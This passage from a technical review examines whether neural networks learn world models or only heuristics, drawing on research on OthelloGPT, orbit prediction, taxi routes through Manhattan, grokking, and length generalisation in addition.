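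Lin and colleagues (2024) found part of the answer by studying individual neurons, the units inside each layer whose activity rises and falls with the input. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) extended this work in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, and report that one neuron follows a rule about four neighbouring squares. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". The rule is often right, because a disc placed at A4 may trap the discs beside it. But if B4 and C4 belong to the player about to move and D4 is empty, nothing has been trapped, and other neurons have to correct the error. The rule also covers only these four squares, so the network needs other rules for the rest of the board.

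Vafa and colleagues cite this analysis as evidence that Othello-GPT relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules of thumb, instead of a coherent world model. To measure how far this description applies, Singh and colleagues built a decision tree for each neuron that predicts its activity from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In the sixth of the eight layers (numbered layer 5), these trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons detect a pattern that makes a move legal, such as an empty square followed along a diagonal by one of the opponent's discs and then one of the player's own.

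The researchers then switched off the neurons that respond to one such pattern. For squares away from the centre, the probability of the move fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 8% of the positions where a different pattern did. The neurons therefore do roughly what the trees describe, but the network can usually still predict the move without them. More than half of the neurons in that layer did not fit a short rule, and Singh and colleagues note that other research has found mechanisms for flipping discs that work across the whole game. The bag of heuristics describes part of the network well but may not apply to all of it.

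Local rules can be fully accurate. For the 60 playable squares, there are 960 combinations of a square, a direction and a number of trapped discs that can make a move legal. A network that represents the board accurately could find every legal move by checking each of these patterns. On an 8 by 8 board, its answers would always match those of the general rule, just as plus and quus match for numbers below 57. The two methods would give different answers on a bigger board, but Othello-GPT has no symbols for the additional squares, so nobody can test it on one.

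The network also seems not to need the whole board every time. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game onwards, it often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the correct board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a simpler method may be enough. But changing a disc in late positions still changed the predictions appropriately, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network seems to use the board and a simpler method at the same time.

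### A test of what the network learns next

All these experiments examine the network while it predicts moves. Vafa and colleagues asked whether the network also uses the board when it learns a new task. Their method, the inductive bias probe, fine-tunes a model on many small artificial datasets and doesn't examine its internal activity. They applied it to Othello, planetary orbits and a simple problem they call a lattice.

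In the lattice problem, a marker starts on the first of five squares in a row, and a record lists its steps as left, right or stay. To make a dataset, the researchers give each square a random label, 0 or 1, and give each record the label of the square where the marker ends up. They fine-tune the model on 100 of these records, then collect its predictions for others. They repeat this 100 times with new labels, always starting from the same original model. The table shows what a learner that tracks the marker's position might predict in four of these datasets.

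| Record | Final square | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, left | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right, stay, stay | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right, right, stay | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The same-state score measures how consistently a model gives the same prediction for records that end in the same state. Here the predictions for the two records that end on square 2 always agree, so the score is perfect. The different-state score measures how well the model distinguishes records that end in different states. The labels of squares 2 and 3 are unrelated, so predictions for them should agree only by chance, as they do in two of the four datasets. A learner that used only the last step would do badly on both scores, because it would always give the same prediction for the two records ending in "stay", which end on different squares, and would sometimes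 give different predictions for the two that end on square 2.

Both scores run from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one. Neither is enough alone, since a model that made the same prediction for every record would get a same-state score of 1 and a different-state score of 0.

Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models that had first learned to predict moves, and compared them with models of the same design that started fine-tuning with random weights. In Othello, the state is the whole board. The table gives results for transformers, LSTMs and Mamba, a more recent design that, like an LSTM, keeps a running memory.

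| | Same state, untrained | Same state, trained on moves | Different state, untrained | Different state, trained on moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, transformer | 0.268 | 0.483 | 0.742 | 0.677 |
| Lattice, LSTM | 0.456 | 0.782 | 0.718 | 0.921 |
| Othello, transformer | 0.708 | 0.703 | 0.843 | 0.624 |
| Othello, LSTM | 0.438 | 0.563 | 0.681 | 0.610 |
| Othello, Mamba | 0.303 | 0.682 | 0.929 | 0.728 |

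The Othello transformer's most probable move was legal 99.9% of the time, but learning to predict moves had not improved its same-state score and had made its different-state score much worse. The other four designs that Vafa and colleagues tested on Othello improved on the same-state score but also did worse on the different-state score. In the lattice problem, scores were high when the row had only two squares and fell as the row grew longer.

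The researchers attribute this to the models grouping boards by their legal moves. Many different boards allow exactly the same moves, and training a model to predict moves does little to make it distinguish them. For the transformer, the different-state score was 0.458 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.625 for pairs with different ones. The researchers also fine-tuned Mamba models to output the whole board. The models often got some squares wrong, but the incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one.

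The low different-state score may exaggerate the problem. Random labels can assign unrelated answers to two boards that differ by a single disc. A network that stores each square separately will have very similar activity for two such boards, so it will tend to give them the same prediction even if it has recorded both correctly. This doesn't explain the same-state score, because those boards are identical. The test also covered only a small part of the game, because all the records came from different orders of the same ten opening moves.

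Training on moves helped much more when the new task was a natural question about the board. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to identify which colour had more discs. A transformer first trained to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started with random weights. When the task was to identify whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half of the board, the figures were 96.5% and 85.5%.

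### How a network can use the board without building on it

The interventions show that Othello-GPT calculates its moves from a stored board, while the inductive bias probe suggests that similar networks don't naturally rely on the board when they learn new tasks. These findings are compatible because they concern different parts of the network. Training on moves produces a board in the middle layers and teaches the later layers to turn it into legal moves. Fine-tuning on a new task has to change those later layers, starting from activity that contains the board but also traces of the order of moves and a nearly finished list of legal ones. With only 100 examples, many combinations of these fit the new labels, and nothing in the original training favored those that use only the board.

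Part of the dispute is about what the term "world model" should mean. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), three of the researchers behind Othello-GPT, define it by what is inside the network. A simple function must be able to read the state of the world from the network's activity, but the same kind of function must not be able to read it directly from the input, because the network's own processing must have made the state readable. They also ask whether the output depends on this stored state. They deliberately leave behaviour out of the definition, because a program could predict every board in noughts and crosses from a lookup table without having a model of the game. The definition also doesn't require the network to represent the effects of actions. Othello-GPT meets this definition, but that doesn't settle whether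 its knowledge of the board will help with anything except predicting moves.

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, argues that deep learning systems often have a real but "fractured" understanding. On this view, they capture genuine regularities, but through separate rules that each work in some cases rather than a few principles that work in all of them. This account fits the Othello evidence better than the claim that the network only memorised moves or the claim that it fully grasps the game.

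In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on standard Othello and a variant at the same time, with 20 million games of each, to test how networks store the board when they have to learn two sets of rules. In one variant, the same moves are legal on any given board, but only the two outermost discs in a trapped line change colour, so the same list of moves can produce different boards in the two games. The network represented the board in nearly the same way in both games, and the researchers could alter its representation in one game with a probe trained on the other. A few components in the middle layers determined which rules the network applied. When the researchers shifted these components towards the variant, the network almost stopped predicting moves that were legal only in standard Othello. This is good evidence that knowledge of the board and knowledge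 of the rules can be partly separate, although the network had trained on both games and never had to adapt to a new one.

Another variant removes trapped discs instead of flipping them and allows any move next to one of the player's own discs. Chawla and colleagues estimate that among 20 million games of this variant, at most about one would still be legal in standard Othello after 12 moves. When they gave the network such rare sequences, a probe could read the standard board with about 99% accuracy but the variant's board with only about 67%. Treating these games as standard Othello was the right assumption for predicting the next move, but it left the network without an accurate board for the variant, even though it had learned the variant's rules.

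## Predicting orbits and city routes without the law or the map

Besides Othello, Vafa and colleagues tested networks on planetary orbits, where people moved from good predictions to a general law in the 17th century. Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and his rules predict where the planet will be. Isaac Newton later gave a law for the force between any two bodies:

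F = G × m₁ × m₂ ÷ r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Doubling the distance divides the force by four. Combined with Newton's laws of motion, this formula produces Kepler's ellipses. It also lets us calculate things that an ellipse fitted to past positions does not, such as how hard the Sun pulls on Mars or where a planet would go if its star lost half its mass. A network that had learned Newton's law should need only a few examples to start predicting forces correctly.

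### Ten million simulated solar systems

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They calculated each planet's orbit separately, ignoring the planets' small pull on each other. For each system, they recorded 1,000 positions at intervals of either a week or six months. They then divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins to turn the positions into tokens, the symbols that a transformer reads. The full dataset contained 20 billion tokens.

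A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict a planet's next position. On systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means they account for all the variation in the positions. A planet moves little in a week, so assuming it stays where it is also gives a small error. But even 100 steps ahead, the network's mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from that assumption.

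### Fitting formulas to the predicted forces

The researchers then fine-tuned the network to predict force. For the eight planets of our solar system, they gave it the size and direction of the true force at 1% of the points on each orbit. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

In a larger test, the researchers fine-tuned the network to predict only the size of the force, using 10,000 simulated systems with one planet each. They then applied symbolic regression to its predictions, in which a program tries many formulas built from simple operations and keeps those that fit well without being too long. If the network had applied Newton's law, the program should have found it. Instead, the program found a different formula in each of five samples. The table shows two of them beside Newton's law, leaving out constant factors.

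| Source | Formula for the force |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁ × m₂ ÷ r² |
| Second sample | cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) |
| Fourth sample | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1 ÷ m₁) |

The formula for the second sample does not contain the distance. Under the other formula, the force would repeatedly rise and fall as the planet moved away from its star.

For comparison, Vafa and colleagues used an "oracle" that received the true positions, velocities and masses. It predicts the force at a new point from the two most similar points in its training data, so it doesn't contain Newton's law either. Symbolic regression recovered the law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, which shows that the method works when the predictions are good.

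Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample. However, the five samples were random draws of 1,000 points from the same set of test systems, and one fine-tuned network made all the predictions. If these predictions followed no simple formula, symbolic regression would fit their noise and produce a different formula for each draw. The result is good evidence that the predictions do not follow Newton's law, but weak evidence that the network has several laws.

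### A planet's mass leaves no trace on its path

There is a more serious problem with the comparison. The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, but in these simulations its path does not. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so a planet of mass m accelerates towards a star of mass M at a rate of

(G × M × m ÷ r²) ÷ m = G × M ÷ r²

and m cancels out. A pebble and a giant planet that start from the same place at the same velocity will follow the same orbit. Astronomers can work out the masses of real planets because planets pull on their moons, their star and each other. The simulation left out the pull between planets and treated the star's movement as negligible.

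The simulated planets' masses differed by a factor of up to 10,000. Even a learner that fully understood gravity could not calculate the force in a new system from the positions alone. The oracle received the masses, which the transformer lacked.

Vafa and colleagues partly allow for this by including two force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. Within one system, the force times the squared distance is constant, so one force value is enough to calculate the others. But the network does not receive that value as an input when it predicts the forces. It has to recognise the system and recall the value from training, so the task tests memory as well as physics. A fairer oracle would have received the same positions and force values without the masses.

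Three of their other experiments avoid the problem. In the test on our solar system, they rescaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the planet's mass from the calculation. The network still did badly, even though the rescaled force depends only on the planet's position relative to the Sun and on how close its orbit comes to the Sun.

They also trained a new network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, which both orbit their common centre of mass. Both masses can be calculated from the positions, because a body three times as heavy as the other has an orbit a third of the size, and the size and period of the orbits give the total mass. Yet symbolic regression found a force proportional to m₁ ÷ eʳ, which leaves out one of the masses and depends on distance in the wrong way.

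The third experiment used large language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received a planet's positions and ten force values from the same orbit in its prompt, so it did not need the mass or any fine-tuning. Most predictions were poor, though the prompt did not identify the values as forces. The missing masses therefore weaken the evidence from the five formulas but do not explain all the failures.

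### What fine-tuning can reveal

Vafa and colleagues present their method as a test of how a network learns, not of what it already contains. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning can destroy the knowledge researchers hope to find.

They repeated the orbit experiment and compared the network's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. In the deeper layers, the network had discarded quantities that vary along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and relied on constants such as mass. This reduces the error effectively because the force changes only two- or threefold along a typical simulated orbit but can differ by a factor of thousands between systems.

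Internò and colleagues recommend training a linear probe on the unchanged network instead. In experiments on fluids and orbits, they report that some probes' predictions had correlations above 0.90 with the true physical quantities in unfamiliar conditions. After fine-tuning, the correlation was about 0.05 in some cases. Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. In a simulated supernova, fine-tuned networks predicted energy well even though the original networks had failed to learn how the explosion develops.

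As in Othello, a successful probe has limited value as evidence because a network may contain information that it does not use. For a given star, the force per unit of mass depends only on the planet's distance. If a network represents the planet's position with hundreds of numbers, a linear probe may be able to use them to approximate many functions of that distance, including Newton's, even if the network never calculates a force. The probes show that fine-tuning can hide what a network contains, but they do not show that the original network used Newton's law to predict orbits.

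### Two past positions or a hundred

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure in the transformer's inductive bias, starting with how it handled coordinates. The original network treated the 7,000 bins as unrelated symbols, so at the start of training it had no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. A linear probe of what it had learned about these symbols recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues consider this too inaccurate for calculating distances, though they acknowledge that the network might store the positions in a form that a linear probe can't read.

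They therefore gave their own transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. But small errors then accumulated when a network continued an orbit from its own predictions, and planets often fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the positions during training made the predictions much more stable.

The networks still did not represent force precisely until Liu and colleagues limited how many past positions the networks could use. The table shows how well linear probes could read the force and the shape of the ellipse from the networks' activity.

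| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 0.9 | About 0.998 |
| 2 | About 0.999 | About 0.9 |

Liu and colleagues call the first network Keplerian and the second Newtonian. The Keplerian network predicted more accurately, which they attribute to its lower sensitivity to noise. Training for accurate prediction therefore does not favor Newton's method when a network has enough past positions to fit an ellipse.

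The near-perfect result for force follows almost directly from the limit of two positions. When the time step is short,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network that receives only a planet's current and previous positions must calculate its acceleration to predict the next position accurately. Liu and colleagues limited the input to these two positions because they knew that a planet's next position depends on its current position and velocity, so they supplied part of the physics themselves.

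They also gave every system the same star. Two positions show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but it takes a third to show how strongly its star pulls on it. In the original data, the stars' masses varied by a factor of ten, so a network limited to two positions could not have predicted those orbits well. Liu and colleagues suggest that a Newtonian network would perform better in situations unlike its training data, but they describe this as speculation.

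### Newton's other laws as a starting point

An earlier project had recovered Newton's law of gravitation from real data by building more physics into the network. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022) used 30 years of data on 31 bodies, comprising the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. Their graph network calculates an interaction for each of the 465 pairs of bodies and adds up those acting on each body. It makes the two interactions in a pair equal and opposite, following Newton's third law. It then follows his second law by dividing each body's total by an adjustable number, which plays the role of mass, to get the body's acceleration.

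The network had to learn these masses and how the interaction depends on them and on distance. Symbolic regression then recovered the law of gravitation from the learned interactions. When the researchers re-estimated the masses with this formula, the results were almost exactly right. This was possible because the real planets and moons pull on each other, unlike the planets in the simulation by Vafa and colleagues. The network also trained directly on accelerations, whereas the transformer trained only on positions.

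The experiment shows that a network can find a missing law within a framework that people provide. Lemos and colleagues say themselves that nobody can discover a theory without some assumptions.

Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, tested a weaker form of guidance. They trained transformers both to predict orbits and to report each planet's angular momentum, a quantity that stays constant along an orbit. This improved the networks' forecasts, even though the networks did not use the reported value to make them. But more accurate reports of physical quantities did not always lead to better long forecasts.

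These successes are compatible with the result for the ordinary transformer. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa says his team wanted to know whether AI models had so far progressed from prediction to a world model, not whether they could.

### Taxi rides without a map

A city's streets provide a simpler test because the number of places is limited and every connection between them is known. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used the start and end points of real taxi rides to create routes through Manhattan. Their map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each route lists its start and destination, then compass directions such as "N" or "SW". They trained transformers to predict the next direction without giving them the map.

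The researchers trained networks on three kinds of routes: shortest paths, shortest paths after random changes to street lengths, and random walks. In all three cases, the networks predicted a legal turn almost 100% of the time. For new pairs of places, 96% to 99% of complete routes were valid, and the network trained on shortest paths found the shortest one 97% of the time.

Legal turns can be weak evidence that a system has learned a map. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, all seven columns are open for most of the game. A program that chooses a column at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move more than 99% of the time.

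They therefore examined longer continuations. Two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination should allow the same directions from there. A network with the true map would score 1 on this test. The network trained on random walks scored 0.50, the one trained on shortest paths 0.10, and the one trained on altered shortest paths 0.05.

The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. Their software added a false street only when real streets could not account for a route. The map for the random-walk network contained streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over other streets. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

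### Forced detours

To test whether the networks could find a new route, Vafa and colleagues sometimes replaced the chosen direction with a random legal one that still allowed the taxi to reach its destination. The table shows the percentage of routes that remained valid for different chances of a replacement at each turn.

| Training routes | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
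| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Altered shortest paths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

The shortest-path routes had about 40 directions on average, so at 1%, roughly a third of them would include at least one replacement. The share of valid routes fell by 30 percentage points, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make that network fail. A driver with a map would plan a new route from the next intersection.

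The random-walk network had about 39 times as much training data as the shortest-path network, but quantity alone does not explain its advantage. The network trained on altered shortest paths had 14 times as much data as the shortest-path network and was no more robust. Random walks also show what happens after a turn away from the destination, and efficient routes rarely include such turns. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern when they forced unexpected moves in Othello. A network trained on random games still played almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

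Even the random-walk network succeeded only 51% of the time when the researchers replaced 75% of its choices with the legal direction to which it gave the lowest probability.

### A good map and a lost taxi

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) dispute that these failures show a bad map. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy from the random-walk network's internal activity. They then changed that activity to represent the taxi at a different intersection, next to its destination. For 94% of the intersections they tested, the network chose the right direction from the new location more than half the time. Separate probes identified the next intersection along 89% of the streets.

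According to Beckmann and colleagues, this network has an accurate map but sometimes misidentifies the taxi's position on it. The network represents thousands of intersections with overlapping patterns of activity. After many moves, and with the destination far away, the pattern for the current intersection weakens and the pattern for another can become dominant. The network may then produce a direction that is legal at that other intersection but not at the current one. Such situations made up 0.1% of the positions in ordinary routes but 5.4% of those in the routes used to draw the map.

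This could also explain why the implied map looked so much worse than one with random errors, because the network's errors came in particular situations. When the researchers strengthened the pattern for the correct intersection after every move, the success rate with forced detours rose from 63% to 72%, which supports their explanation, although more than a quarter of the routes still failed.

The defence does not extend to the networks trained on efficient routes. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of the intersections in the shortest-path network and 17% in the one trained on altered shortest paths. Both networks represented the general direction of the destination but completed almost none of the routes with forced detours. Training on shortest paths gave a network a much poorer map than training on random walks did.

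## Addition with more digits than in training

The taxi networks had to learn thousands of separate facts about one city. Addition follows a rule short enough to teach a child. Because the rule works for numbers of any length, researchers can train a network on short sums and test it on longer ones. Most networks do badly on this test. Small networks have learned an exact method for a simpler kind of addition, but it has no columns and no longer sums to test them on.

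### Adding around a dial

In modular addition, numbers wrap around to zero, like positions on a dial. On a dial with 97 positions, from 0 to 96, adding 60 and 50 gives 13, because 110 is 13 more than 97. There are 97 × 97 = 9,409 possible addition problems. In a typical experiment, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) trains networks on 1,882 of these problems and tests them on the other 7,527. The networks receive each number as an arbitrary symbol, as Othello-GPT did each square.

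Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found that a network could memorise its training examples while its accuracy on new ones remained at chance, and then reach 100% on new ones after much more training. They called this delayed success grokking. Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do You Grok?*, offer an explanation. They prove that early in training, when the network still behaves like a simpler type of model, it can't do well on new sums unless it has trained on a fixed fraction of all possible sums. The network leaves this phase only after it has fitted the training examples, and it can then reach solutions that need far fewer examples.

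Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network had learned, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The network treats each number as an angle. For a dial with p positions and a whole number k, let w = 2πk ÷ p. The network represents the number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. It then combines them using a rule from trigonometry:

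cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb)

A similar rule gives the sine. Finally, the network gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest, at 1, when c is the right answer. If k is 1 and p is 97, the answers on either side score 0.998, so the network adds up the scores for several values of k. The wrong answers that score close to 1 are different for each k, and only the right answer scores 1 for every k.

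This algorithm gives the right answer for every pair, including those the network never saw. But the number of positions is part of w, so the method works for only one dial. The network also has no symbol for 97 or 98, so it cannot take them as inputs. *Mechanistic Insights into Grokking from the Embedding Layer* (2025) points out that addition on a dial with 96 positions has the same structure as multiplication on one with 97, if zero is left out. When the symbols are arbitrary, the two tasks differ only in how the symbols are named. The network has therefore learned how the symbols form a cycle, but nothing that identifies them as quantities.

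### A carry that changes every digit

Ordinary addition has no such limit, because people can write any number with the same ten digits. To add 478 and 522, a person starts at the right. There, 8 and 2 make 10, so the person writes 0 and carries 1. In the middle column, 7, 2 and the carried 1 make 10 again, and so do 4, 5 and the carried 1 in the leftmost column, which gives 1,000. If the rightmost digit of 522 were 1 instead of 2, there would be no carries and every digit of the answer would change, giving 999.

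Each column in an addition involves only two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, so there are 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases to learn. All of them occur in sums of two-digit numbers. A network that has learned them starts to have difficulty when it must find the right digits to combine in longer numbers.

A transformer needs information about the order of its input, and the simplest way to provide it is to number the positions from left to right. In "49+07=056", the two ones digits are in positions 2 and 5. In "049+007=0056", they are in positions 3 and 7. A network that has learned to add the digits in positions 2 and 5 will add the 4 of the first number to a zero in the second. The longer format also has positions that no training example filled, so training never adjusted the network's representation of them.

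### Two-digit sums with an extra zero

In *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, Shintani (2026) measured this effect on its own. Shintani trained a very small transformer on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. It got 92.0% of them right, but only 0.08% when each number had an extra zero in front. Only the input format had changed, since the network had seen every sum in training.

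Training on both formats raised the score on the longer format to 44%, but the network still got every real three-digit sum wrong when no carry reached the hundreds column. No sum of two two-digit numbers exceeds 198, so in training the hundreds digit of the answer was always 1 if there was a carry into that column and 0 if there wasn't. The network had learned to choose the hundreds digit from the carry alone. For 241 + 320, a network that does this will put 0 in the hundreds place instead of 5.

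Shintani then added training examples aimed at one kind of error at a time. The table gives the percentage of three-digit sums that the network got entirely right. The last two rows are for a slightly larger network.

| Training examples added | No carry into hundreds | Carry into hundreds | Answer of 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer format only | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Hundreds digit | 3.3 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
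| Lower digits, together with the correct upper digits | 54 | 70 | 59 |
| Control for the tens examples | 71 | 75 | 66 |
| Tens digit | 80 | 86 | 82 |

The examples for the hundreds digit corrected the shortcut, while the same amount of ordinary extra data did not. In sums with no carry into the hundreds, the network now got the first two digits of the answer right 69% of the time, but in only 5% of those cases were the last two digits both right as well. It had to learn separately to follow the correct first two digits with the correct last two. After that, nearly all the remaining errors in such answers were in the tens digit.

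By the end, the network had received a lot of help with exactly the kinds of sum in the test, so the 82% reflects adaptation. The network was also so small that it failed on 8% of the sums it had trained on. The order of the failures may therefore differ in larger networks. The experiment does show that knowing all 200 cases is far from enough, and that a single score for three-digit addition can hide several unrelated problems.

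### Reversed digits and position hints

Researchers have found several ways to make long sums easier for a transformer. One is to write the numbers and the answer backwards, so that 478 + 522 becomes "874+225=0001". A transformer writes its answer from left to right, so in the normal order it has to work out every carry before it writes the first digit. In the reversed order, it starts with the ones, and each later digit depends only on the two digits in its column and one carry. It can work out that carry from the previous column. For example, if the digits there were 8 and 2 and it wrote 0, the carry must be 1.

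Position hints help the network find the matching digits in a longer number, which reversal doesn't do. Some hints put the same marker in front of both ones digits and another in front of both tens digits. Others give digits in the same column the same position number. The network can then look for a matching label instead of counting places. Shintani tried simplified versions of three kinds of hint. Two of them increased the share of individual characters that the network got right in the longer format, but the share of completely correct answers stayed at almost zero. The full published designs have improved performance on longer sums, so this result shows only that a hint may not be enough without some examples in the longer format.

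Some ways of encoding position may even do harm. In *Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, 2026), transformers had to copy ten symbols after a delay. The input length stayed the same, so every position was familiar and only the distance between the original and the copy was new. A transformer with no explicit position information did best. It can still infer order because each symbol can draw information only from those before it. RoPE, the method used in most large language models, did worst. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?* that RoPE captures how far apart two symbols are but not that the same rule applies in every column. Their experiments used repeating sequences rather than long sums, so they support the argument only indirectly.

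### Short programs for transformers

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed a general account of which tasks transformers can extend to longer problems. They defined RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations are easy for a transformer's layers to carry out. They conjectured that a transformer will tend to solve longer problems than those in training if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length, and if the training data are varied enough to rule out even shorter programs that work only on short problems.

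For example, a program can copy a list of any length if every symbol in it is different, because it can find the last symbol it copied in the original list and write the one that follows. If symbols repeat, this search finds several places, so the program has to keep track of its position, which is much harder in RASP-L. Ordinary addition has a similar difficulty, because matching the columns requires arithmetic with positions. With markers in front of the digits, the program only has to look for the same marker.

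The conjecture gives a reason why hints and reversed digits help, and a way to measure how simple a task is for a transformer. It is less useful for predicting what a particular network will do, because some training runs succeed on longer sums and others fail even when the design, data and task, and therefore the shortest program, are the same.

### Help from a related task

A network can also learn to add longer numbers from a related task. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, trained transformers on reversed addition with up to 16 digits. These networks could not add longer numbers. The researchers then trained new networks on addition and related tasks together, with up to 32 digits in the related tasks. In one experiment, the related tasks were adding each column without carrying and marking the columns where a carry occurs. In another, the related task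 was subtraction. The new networks could often add numbers as long as those they could handle in the related task.

Addition did not improve when the second task was to copy the first number, in the same format and at the greater length, so training on longer inputs was not enough by itself. A second task helped most when its maximum length was between half and twice that of addition. The networks that improved tended to use the same attention heads, the parts that fetch information from other positions, for both tasks.

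This is good evidence that the networks reused part of one procedure in another. However, they had already practised both halves of addition, adding without carries and marking the carries, at the full 32 digits, so only combining them at that length was new. Results also varied considerably between five runs that differed only in their random starting weights.

Earlier training on ordinary text and code seems to help too. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned successive versions of a small language model, SmolLM-360M, on reversed addition. Versions that had trained longer on text and code did better on longer sums, although they could hardly do reversed addition before the fine-tuning.

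### Using the same layers again

An ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers, but a longer sum may need more steps. A looped transformer applies the same few layers repeatedly, so it can take more steps without more weights. Using the same weights in every pass also favours a procedure that repeats.

Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, trained looped transformers to add binary numbers of fewer than 20 digits, then tested them on 20 to 60 digits. They compared four ways of setting the number of loops in training, with 32 runs of each. In the learned version, a small added part of the network is trained to choose when to stop, with a higher reward for a better answer at that point. The table gives the average percentage of answers with every digit correct.

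| Number of loops in training | Using the method's own stopping rule | Using the best number of loops for each sum |
|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 17.8 | 34.2 |
| Same as the number of digits | 14.3 | 22.1 |
| Within 5 of the number of digits | 29.6 | 30.9 |
| Learned | 39.2 | 45.0 |

The last column shows how often the network reached the right answer at some point, whether or not it stopped there. No one could get this score in practice, because choosing the best number of loops requires knowing the answer. With 20 loops every time, the network reached the right answer at some point on about a third of the sums, but stopped on it in only about half of those.

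Kuo and colleagues attribute the problem to a shortcut. If the number of loops always matches the number of digits in training, the network can learn a calculation that is right only after exactly that many loops. Varying the number of loops made the networks' answers more stable, but a stable procedure can still be wrong. When the task was copying a list, learned stopping gave the most consistent results across runs but solved only 41% of the longer problems, compared with 54% for the simpler method of varying the number of loops at random.

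Looping alone also doesn't guarantee accuracy on longer sums. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) reports that accuracy fell on sums with more than the 8 digits used in training, even though the test supplied the correct earlier digits before the network predicted each new one.

### Proofs for longer problems

For some simpler tasks, researchers can prove when a transformer will succeed on longer problems. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks in which a transformer applies a list of operations to a starting state and writes down each intermediate state. The proofs cover a one-layer transformer with no position information.

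How far a network can go beyond the length of its training problems depends on how many operations lead from one state to another. On a dial with six positions, only one rotation takes the pointer from 2 to 5. In tasks like this, a network trained on short problems can solve much longer ones. Another task is to follow one card through a series of shuffles of five cards, where 24 of the 120 possible shuffles move the card from second place to fifth. Because so many shuffles have the same effect on the card, the network finds it harder to focus on the relevant step in a long list, and it can solve problems only up to a fixed multiple of the training length.

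The network can get past this limit by solving problems twice as long as before, training on its own solutions, and then doubling the length again. Huang and colleagues prove that this can continue up to the maximum length their setting allows.

The proofs do not cover addition. A carry is also a state that changes from column to column, but two digits that sum to more than 9 always produce a carry, whether or not the previous column did. Unlike a rotation or a shuffle, this step cannot be undone, because it erases the previous state, so it belongs to neither of the two types of task.

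### A million digits

Networks can add extremely long numbers when their design contains more of the procedure. Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained a network with 99 weights on 16-digit binary numbers. It added correctly in every test, with numbers of up to a million digits. The network is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update by the same rule, each using only its own state and its neighbours'. After each step, the network rounds every cell to a definite symbol, which stops small errors from building up. It finishes when the cells stop changing.

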